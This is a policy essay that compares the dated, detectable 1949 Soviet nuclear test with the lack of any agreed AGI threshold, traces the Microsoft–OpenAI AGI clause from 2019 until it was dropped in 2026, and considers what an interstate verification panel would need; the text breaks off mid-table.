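# Why no agreed moment marks the arrival of AGI, and what that means for deterrence and arms control

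## What a dated threshold does, and why nuclear weapons had one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies do not agree on an exact definition, and no single event would show the world that a company or state had built it. A nuclear test, by contrast, leaves physical evidence that other states can collect and date, whether or not the testing state wants them to. Governments have based threats, war plans and treaties on such evidence.

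The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. Burr (2009) draws on declassified American records to describe how Washington found out. On 3 September a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped airborne dust, and technicians later found radioactive traces on them. The reading was only 85 counts per minute, 35 above the official threshold of significance, according to Northrup and Rock, who worked in the detection programme. It was also the network's 112th alert, and natural occurrences such as earthquakes had caused all the others. So the Air Force sent up more flights, and two laboratories, Tracerlab and Los Alamos, analysed the samples separately.

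*Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes the US Navy's own method. Navy chemists extracted fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium or plutonium atoms, from rainwater in Alaska and Washington. These remains decay at different speeds, so the chemists could use their proportions to estimate when the explosion happened, which was probably no earlier than 24 August. President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

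Until then, the CIA's estimates had been wrong by almost four years. In 1948 and 1949 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, and Burr notes that one CIA office repeated this date three days before Truman spoke. The CIA corrected the mistake only after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the property that AI lacks "threshold observability". He is discussing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain, and expects nothing like the paper filters to reveal when the first such system goes into use. He also does not expect intelligence services to know when recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly doing the research that produces more capable AI) has properly begun. Governments already misjudge each other's progress in AI, as the surprise over cheap, capable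 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and they have no equivalent of a nuclear explosion to correct their estimates.

### Where the term AGI came from

The term "AGI" began as a complaint about the direction of AI research. In the late 1990s the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world's best player, and some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the goal of building broadly capable machines. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they adopted "AGI" as a name for that older goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, took it as an insult to everyone with narrower aims.

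The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)* credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, with popularising the term AGI from 2002. Goertzel meant a system with some self-understanding and control over itself, able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Later usage dropped much of this. Because robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

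Usage has also shifted in the other direction, towards superintelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how good it is, two dimensions that people now often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares mainly about generality can conclude, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford did in 2023, that AGI is already here. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of the AGI programme, denies that today's systems are even general, because they must take in the whole internet to learn what they know. More data about the models would not obviously settle this, since the two sides want the word to mean different things. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that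 he expects machines to pass on the way to superintelligence. Outsiders would find it hard to see when machines had passed an arbitrary point on a continuous scale.

### What a threshold event supplies

A threshold event is one that shows outsiders, at a known date, that an actor has gained a capability. A nuclear test does this unusually well because of several properties, which are worth considering separately because a substitute for AI might have only some of them.

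A nuclear test gives something close to a yes-or-no answer, because once a state has set off a chain reaction, nobody has to estimate how close it is to doing so. Other states can also detect the test, since debris crosses borders, and attribute it to one actor. American meteorologists traced the radioactive air of September 1949 back to a detonation between 27 and 29 August. Burr reports that later work with acoustic records apparently fixed the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes.

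A test is hard to fake as well as to hide, as the Soviet reply to Truman shows. The New Zealand Press Association's *GRAVE DOUBTS HELD*, a dispatch of that week, records that the official news agency Tass attributed the reports to large-scale blasting for canals, mines and power stations, and added that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947. Officials in Washington did not believe the earlier date, because they thought the Soviets could hardly have had a bomb without testing it and that American instruments would have detected a test. Burr's account suggests that they were too confident in the instruments, since the detection network was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949. But the Navy had other evidence. In July 1948 one of its chemists had sampled pond water in Alaska and found no fission products, from which Friedman and colleagues conclude that the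 Soviets had exploded no bomb in the atmosphere for several years before that.

The last property is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it too. Detection alone does not produce it. For most of September 1949, Soviet leaders knew that they had tested a bomb, and so did a growing circle of people in Washington, but the Soviets did not know that they had been detected. Burr thinks that Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had no idea that the Americans could detect a test and had wanted secrecy to avoid spurring their weapons programme. His fear was justified, since the loss of the American monopoly helped prompt NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending. An actor that crosses a threshold may therefore have good reason to conceal it, and a threshold event is valuable to everyone else partly because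 it makes the crossing public anyway.

Common knowledge matters because rivals have to coordinate even when they cannot negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how they can do this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Each answer stood out only because people expected others to expect it, and Schelling called such answers focal points. Limits in war work similarly. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and each side will suspect the other of stretching the answer. A nuclear explosion is a conspicuous line, but "AI that does 70 per cent of office tasks" is not, because each side knows the other could as reasonably have picked 60 or 80.

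Several policies depend on such lines. Deterrence prevents an action by making the expected harm to whoever takes it exceed the expected benefit. The expected harm is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a rival who thinks nobody will notice has little to fear from even a terrible threat. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, so its timing depends on a guess about how close the rival is. Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Verification is how the parties check that the others comply, and it requires something they can check.

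### The explosion as a legal marker

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), made a nuclear explosion the legal test for being a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX defines such a state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states met the test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to transfer such devices to anyone. All other parties promised not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

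The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. Its drafters did not need a definition to sort the parties under Article IX, because whether a state had exploded a device by a given day was a matter of record. The words "or other nuclear explosive device" also rule out the argument that a particular explosion was not a weapon. The date fixed the legal list permanently at five states. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but do not count as nuclear-weapon states, as Africa Portal (2023) explains, because they had exploded nothing by January 1967 and never joined the treaty. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks arsenals, counts nine nuclear-armed states.

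Verification under the treaty relies on nuclear material rather than explosions, because inspectors who waited for an explosion would arrive too late. Article III directs them to the uranium and plutonium that a state would have to divert from peaceful use before it could build a bomb. The treaty therefore depends on two observable things, a past explosion that determines which duties a state has and nuclear material that inspectors can track to check whether the state is keeping them.

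### Where the nuclear marker was less clear

The nuclear case was not entirely tidy, because some senior US officials doubted the evidence of a Soviet test. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, records that in mid-September 1949 an adviser told Defense Secretary Louis Johnson that 95 per cent of the experts accepted the evidence. Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. Three days before the public announcement, Truman was not certain that the Russians had the bomb, and the announcement referred to an atomic explosion, not a weapon. In 1953, a few days after leaving office, and after his own administration had reported three Soviet explosions, Truman still told an interviewer "I am not convinced they have the bomb", according to Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS*. The congressional committee on atomic energy replied that nobody in the history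 of intelligence had examined such clear evidence so exhaustively.

There was little reason to doubt that a test had taken place. Several laboratories had reached the same result by different methods, and the doubters delayed the announcement but did not stop it. They had a stronger case about what the test implied, since one tested device did not give the Soviets an arsenal. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. Yet within weeks of the test, the US Air Force was projecting that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the American Northwest. The explosion established when the Soviets had tested a bomb, but the balance of forces remained as uncertain as before.

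The world agreed that India had exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 but argued over India's name for it, a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that the State Department had warned India in October 1970 that nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. Despite the label, India lost much of the foreign help that had sustained its civilian nuclear programme. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes Raja Ramanna, who had played a key role in the test, conceding in 1997 that it "was a bomb".

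The two years before India's test are at least as relevant to AI. In February 1972, State Department analysts wrote that India might already have assembled a nuclear device. That August, American intelligence judged that India could produce one within a few days to a year of deciding to, and put the chances that it had decided at "roughly even". India more or less had the capability, but no datable event had marked it, so analysts had to guess at India's intentions, and the test took Washington by surprise.

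No acknowledged event marks Israel's arrival as a nuclear power. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and since the 1960s has said only that it "will not be the first to introduce" them to the Middle East. Nautilus Institute's *ISRAEL’S NC3 PROFILE* treats this formula as the essence of Israel's policy. Its meaning depends on the word "introduce", which the American official Paul Warnke and Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, interpreted differently while negotiating a sale of fighter aircraft in November 1968. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* recounts that Warnke thought the physical presence of the weapons was enough, while Rabin thought public acknowledgement was also required. In the Pentagon record that the American Center for Democracy quotes, Warnke asked whether an unadvertised, untested device was then not a nuclear weapon, and Rabin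 agreed that it was not. The Nixon administration at first took "introduce" to mean possess. National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) relates that Nixon then decided Washington could tolerate an undeclared Israeli bomb.

That arrangement has held for more than half a century, which is some evidence that states can manage without a threshold event when the powers that could force the issue prefer not to. It is weaker evidence for AI, because Warnke and Rabin disagreed about a word while both knew what object they were discussing. An inspector with full access to Israel's nuclear sites could have reported whether a weapon was there, but one with full access to an AI laboratory would still need someone to define AGI before reporting whether the laboratory had it.

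### Three families of definition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AGI is not a milestone, sort its many definitions into three groups in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Some define AGI by its effects on the world, some by a system's internal workings and some by its behaviour in controlled tests.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this is a property of the world, not of any system that could be put in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI run experiments on patients. The threshold also moves, because work that machines take over becomes cheap and people shift to other work. An older proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, to measure progress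 by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, has the same problem more plainly, because a fraction rises gradually and has no date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to accept this in 2024, when he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year.

One advantage of economic effects is that a foreign government can follow employment and output without access to anyone's laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. That forecast may be far too slow, but the figures would still lag behind the capability, and a state that fears a rival's head start wants to know about the capability before it affects the economy.

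Definitions based on internal workings, such as Goertzel's, require humanlike understanding, reasoning or self-knowledge. These properties are hard to observe and harder to measure, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known example is the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the inner qualities the tests were supposed to reveal. Outsiders face a harder task, since they usually cannot examine the system at all. A system could also acquire what Goertzel calls "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" gradually, with no single step that anyone would think to record.

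That leaves behaviour, usually measured by a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Behavioural tests come closest to supplying a dated event, because a system passes an exam on a particular day. But somebody has to choose the exam and the pass mark, and developers can then train a system to do well on that exam while it remains bad at ordinary work. People also disagree about what the same results show. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while others saw marginal improvement. Developers can also run the test in private, so a rival learns the score only if the developer publishes it or somebody leaks it. Silence could mean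 that the system failed, that nobody ran the test, or that the developer is hiding a pass.

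## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. Microsoft had paid for the right to use OpenAI's technology, and that right would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI. These terms became known as the AGI clause. The companies were well placed to agree on what would count as AGI's arrival, because they could afford good lawyers, had engineers who worked with the models, and could rely on courts to enforce their agreement. Even so, they rewrote the clause twice and then dropped it.

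### A definition borrowed from a mission statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2019, to raise the large amount of capital it needed for computing power, it set up a company under the non-profit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, in exchange for exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

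The licence did not cover AGI. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI explained that building a product would cover its costs but change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. According to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted on this limit. Selling AGI to one investor in advance would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

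The 36-page agreement became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the agreement's definition of AGI, which repeats the one in the OpenAI Charter almost word for word. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), dates the Charter to April 2018. The Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", while the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system". If the wording is taken literally, several specialised systems could together satisfy the Charter, but the contract required one system to do most valuable work by itself. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

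Either way, the definition is hard to apply. AGI has to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. A system that outperformed people at every office job but could not do manual work might pass the test by wages in a rich country and fail it by hours worked worldwide. The definition also leaves open how much better than people the system must be, and whether it must do the work in practice or only in a trial. Willison comments that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

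OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) says that this decision belonged to the board, "not Microsoft". GeekWire reports that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison describes a more drastic effect, in which the declaration would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

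Microsoft accepted this because it did not expect the clause to matter. According to The Information, its executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Internal emails reported by GeekWire are consistent with this. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. In July 2019 Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to make most of its money from the deal by selling cloud computing. Both sides thought AGI was remote, so neither had much reason to pay lawyers to define it.

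The board was also badly placed to judge whether a model was AGI, because it would have depended on the company's managers for evidence. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Sam Altman called ChatGPT a "research preview" of existing technology and acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about that specific release.

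### A profit test in 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. That year's agreement added a second standard, "sufficient AGI", which was based on profits. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. Willison quotes the passage, which puts those profits at about $100 billion. In 2025 Wired described the same standard as an addition to the older clause, and reported that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it but could not unreasonably refuse.

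These accounts agree on the sum but seem to differ on whether the original definition survived. The word "only" in the first account suggests that the profit test replaced the board's judgment, while in Wired's account the board kept its power and the contract gained a second test, on which Microsoft had a say. Later reports support Wired's account. The Information itself wrote in its 2025 report on the negotiations that OpenAI could move to cut off access if its board decided that the AI had developed far enough to outsmart humans. GeekWire also describes the terms that applied until October 2025 as depending on a declaration by the board. Both standards were probably in force at once. The investors' documents may have covered only the profit test because it affected their returns, but this is a guess.

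OpenAI could have met the profit test by showing that its systems were able to generate $100 billion in profits, without earning the money first. An accountant could not have settled this from the company's books, because it would have required a forecast of prices, customers, competitors and costs over many years. Two honest analysts could have disagreed by a decade about when OpenAI had become able to earn that much. In 2022, according to notes by its executive Mira Murati, the most-cited goal inside the company was annual revenue of $100 million, a thousandth of the figure in the test. By 2025 revenue had passed $20 billion. Even if all of that had been profit, OpenAI would still have needed about five years at that rate to reach $100 billion.

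The threshold suited the investors. Once they had received the maximum the cap allowed, they had no further claim on profits, so a clause that ended their rights at about that point would cost them little. Hood had remarked in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. The figure therefore came from what the investors were owed and had at most a loose connection with human-level ability. A narrow product that sold extremely well could pass the test. A rival government would care more about a system that could design weapons or break into networks, even if nobody could sell it.

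Microsoft's right to object was better designed. Contracts often use wording like "cannot unreasonably refuse", and it would have let a judge ask whether Microsoft had good reasons for doubting OpenAI's forecast, without having to rule on the nature of intelligence. The right also gave Microsoft some protection against a declaration made for convenience. Microsoft had no need to challenge a failure to declare, because it kept everything as long as OpenAI did not declare AGI.

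### The dispute of 2025

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) assured its customers that the main terms of its contract with OpenAI would run until the contract ended in 2030. These included Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, revenue sharing, and Microsoft's position as the only cloud provider through which outside developers could reach OpenAI's models. A declaration of AGI could have disrupted those terms years earlier. Six years of progress had made that possibility seem less far-fetched than it did in 2019, and the two companies bargained hard over the clause.

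On a podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached AGI. He preferred to use growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy as the benchmark. Nadella had an interest in dismissing such announcements, because a declaration of AGI would hurt Microsoft. But his benchmark relied on published statistics that OpenAI could not produce by itself. It would also have delayed any finding of AGI until long after the technology existed.

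OpenAI had a draft research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that set out a scale for classifying AI systems, but did not release it. Wired reported in June 2025 that the paper could complicate any later claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. A company that can declare AGI at its own discretion has a stronger bargaining position if nobody can check the declaration against a published scale. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its criteria vague for as long as the power to declare AGI had value, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

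Microsoft could also threaten to block OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would replace its capped-profit structure, and the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. Such decisions needed the approval of a majority of investors, weighted by contribution, and GeekWire calculates that Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the planned conversion, even though the company had no vote on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had to complete the conversion by the end of 2025 because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on it.

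OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, and Microsoft could threaten to withhold its consent. Microsoft's threat was much easier to carry out, because nobody could dispute whether it had signed, while a declaration of AGI would probably have led to years of litigation over what the term meant. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and closed the deal on 28 October.

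### Musk's request for a ruling

While the companies negotiated, Musk was trying to have a court decide whether OpenAI had already reached AGI. On 29 February 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California state court, arguing that they had broken a founding promise to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. Among other remedies, his lawyers asked the court to rule that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. They wanted the same ruling on Q*, a model they believed OpenAI was developing.

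Their evidence was mainly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school, and had got 77 per cent on an exam for sommeliers. They also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. None of this fitted the contract's definition very well. The bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers are paid to do, and a system that the researchers themselves called incomplete had probably not overtaken people at most valuable work.

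Musk's lawyers had a better argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and within days he was back with a new board. The lawyers alleged that Altman had hand-picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to make that judgment independently. Messages that later became public support part of this. In an exchange reproduced by GeekWire, Altman proposed board candidates to Microsoft's executives. Nadella rejected one, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, answered another name with "Strong strong no". The messages do not show that anyone chose directors for their views on AGI, but Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration, helped vet the people who could make one.

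Musk was not neutral either, since he had started a rival company, xAI. But his lawsuit was the only attempt by an outsider to challenge a failure to declare AGI, and the contract gave outsiders no way to do so. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, Microsoft would have gone on using it and had no reason to complain. The public, whom the clause was meant to protect, was not a party to the agreement.

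Musk repeated the request in a second lawsuit, in federal court, in August 2024. The text of that claim, in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), adds two newer models, GPT-4T and GPT-4o. Musk asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void, and to rule on AGI only if the licence was valid. His lawyers wrote that the defendants denied that any of the models was AGI.

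The request was no longer in the complaint by 22 May 2025. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) contains 21 claims, ranging from fraud to antitrust and racketeering, but no request for a ruling on AGI. Musk's lawyers said in a footnote that they had rewritten three claims, done some tidying, and otherwise only deleted what the judge had dismissed. The request must therefore have been removed either in an earlier revision or with the claims that Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed on 1 May in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*.

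At trial in the spring of 2026, the jury had to consider whether Altman and Brockman betrayed Musk and OpenAI's founding principles by converting to a for-profit and taking billions from Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*. The jury's verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. The remaining issue against Microsoft was whether it had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

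The verdict in May 2026 was that the lawsuit had been filed too late, so no one had to decide whether the complaint was justified. By then the complaint no longer included the question of whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a court could have settled that question. Judges often interpret vague commercial terms with the help of expert witnesses, and one might have done so here.

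### The expert panel of October 2025

The agreement of 28 October 2025 gave outsiders a role for the first time. OpenAI (2025) announced that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI that the company made. GeekWire's summary differs from OpenAI's wording in having the panel make the declaration itself. The difference matters because a panel that can only review declarations cannot act until the developer makes one.

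The new terms also made less depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and included models made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to the confidential research methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It also received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, in OpenAI's new for-profit company, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

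A wrong finding would therefore have done much less damage than before. Under the old terms, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from the next generation of models, on which products such as its Copilot assistant relied. Under the new terms, wrongly finding that AGI had arrived would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's access to research methods too early, while wrongly finding that it had not would have kept OpenAI paying for too long. The sums are large, but a court can correct such errors by ordering one company to pay the other.

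OpenAI's announcement gave few details of how the panel would work. The company said that independent experts would verify its declaration of AGI, but not who they would be, who would choose them or what would disqualify them. It also did not specify the standard of proof, the tests the panel would run, its access to unreleased models, how long it would have, or whether either company could appeal. The contract may have covered all of this, but outsiders could not tell whether it did.

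The announcement is also imprecise about when AGI counts as having arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last "until" AGI, and the revenue payments until the panel "verifies" AGI. A limit on Microsoft's own work applied before AGI was "declared". A system could meet the definition in March, OpenAI could declare it in June and the panel could confirm it in December. The full contract presumably dealt with such gaps, but the announcement shows that a procedure for confirming AGI can create several possible arrival dates.

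That limit on Microsoft's work was instead based on the amount of computation. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The companies thus chose a quantity that engineers can measure for a restriction that would apply before anyone had agreed that AGI existed. Some of the laws discussed later also use measurable quantities.

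### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people about their partnership. They said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether it had been achieved, remained the same (OpenAI 2026). The public still did not know what that definition was. Even the 2019 wording did not come out until the trial, and by then the clause no longer applied.

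The clause disappeared on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced new terms in identical text that did not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concluded from these words that the AGI clause was dead, and the news report *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* also described the companies as having dropped it.

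| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models made after AGI | To 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |

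Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Every term in the announcement that had depended on AGI was now set by a calendar date or a sum of money, or had ended. OpenAI had made no public declaration of AGI for the panel to review. When its executives spoke of AGI having arrived, later in 2026, this had no effect on the payments.

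### Why the companies dropped it

One explanation for the clause's removal is that nobody could have judged whether AGI had been achieved, and the clause's history gives this some support. The companies began with a broad definition and a board to apply it, added a profit figure, then appointed a panel, and finally dropped the clause. They never published a test that an outsider could have run. Nadella dismissed the idea of declaring AGI at all, and OpenAI held back a paper that might have made its own criteria clearer.

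The other explanation, and the one the companies gave, is that both wanted commercial certainty. They described the amendment as resting on "flexibility, certainty" and a wish to spread the benefits of AI, and they promised greater predictability. The terms look like an ordinary trade. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and received payments that no declaration of AGI could end early. OpenAI accepted those payments in return for a cap on the total and the freedom to sell anywhere. It needed that freedom because it already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, as *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out. New investors would also have wanted to know how much of OpenAI's revenue was promised to Microsoft and for how long.

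These explanations overlap, because a clause that nobody knows how to apply creates commercial uncertainty. But the companies readily accepted other conditions, which suggests that they objected to this one in particular. The SoftBank financing of 2025 depended on OpenAI completing its conversion by the end of the year, and everyone planned around that condition because they would know whether it had been met. If AGI had been as easy to recognise as a completed conversion, investors could have estimated its likely date, discounted for the risk and accepted the clause.

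That is some evidence that vagueness played a part, but it is limited. Microsoft accepted the clause when AGI seemed remote and negotiated it away as AGI came to seem near, and it would have wanted to get out of a precise clause too. If the contract had ended Microsoft's rights on the day a model passed a named exam, Microsoft would have had more reason to bargain as models approached the pass mark, and it would still have had its veto over the restructuring as leverage.

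On balance, the companies' wish for certainty explains the timing and terms of the clause's removal better than the difficulty of deciding whether a model was AGI. That difficulty probably made the clause more troublesome while it lasted, but no panel is known to have examined a model, and no judge ruled on one. Two well-informed parties preferred to make concessions for fixed dates rather than rely on a finding of AGI, but this does not show that an expert panel with a clear mandate would have failed.

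### What a panel between states would need

A government that wanted to tie a treaty to the arrival of AGI might still use the October 2025 panel as a model, but it would have to change what starts a review. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, because verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft, so it made sense to let the company declare first and have outsiders check the claim for exaggeration. A state might instead have a reason to keep quiet, as the Soviet Union did about its first bomb test. A panel between states would therefore need the power to open an inquiry at another party's request or on its own initiative.

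The panel would also need to see unreleased models. If it saw only public products, it could honestly report that it had found nothing while a developer ran a much stronger system internally. The October 2025 terms anticipated such systems by treating models meant only for internal use as part of OpenAI's confidential research. Microsoft had a contractual right to that research and engineers who could use it. Foreign inspectors would have neither unless a treaty gave them access, and the host government would reasonably worry that they might take away methods as well as test results.

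The parties would have to settle in advance what counted as proof and who bore the burden of proof. If the panel had to be almost certain that a state had AGI, a developer could obstruct it by supplying mixed evidence, but if reasonable suspicion were enough, rivals could use the procedure to harass one another. Microsoft and OpenAI could leave such matters to a private contract because a court would hear any dispute. States cannot rely on a court, since a government that dislikes a ruling can ignore it or leave the treaty. States would also need a published definition of AGI, whereas the companies kept theirs private until after they had stopped using it.

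Choosing the members would be harder still. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third, but many of the people who know enough to assess the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. If the United States and China each appointed experts from their own industries, the panel could split along national lines whenever the evidence was unclear. The panel would also have to work quickly, because if it took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it reached a finding.

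States could more easily copy one part of the October 2025 agreement. Before Microsoft and OpenAI handed the decision to an outside panel, they reduced what depended on it, so that either company could survive a wrong answer. A treaty could do the same by making the first consequence of a finding that AGI has arrived more inspections or a temporary limit on computing power. A panel's mistake would then be harmful but reversible, and the losing side would have less reason to reject the result.

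## Definitions of AGI that produce a level or a score

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defined AGI but included no test that an outsider could run. Several groups of researchers have tried to write one that measures how far a system is from AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposed tests and measures, from holding a conversation to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and notes that researchers have not agreed on any of them.

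### Ten domains of ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

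The definition has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 per cent is AGI. Each domain consists of smaller abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for working out unstated rules from feedback. Long-term memory storage includes recalling yesterday's grocery list or keeping to a format a user explained earlier in the week.

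| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
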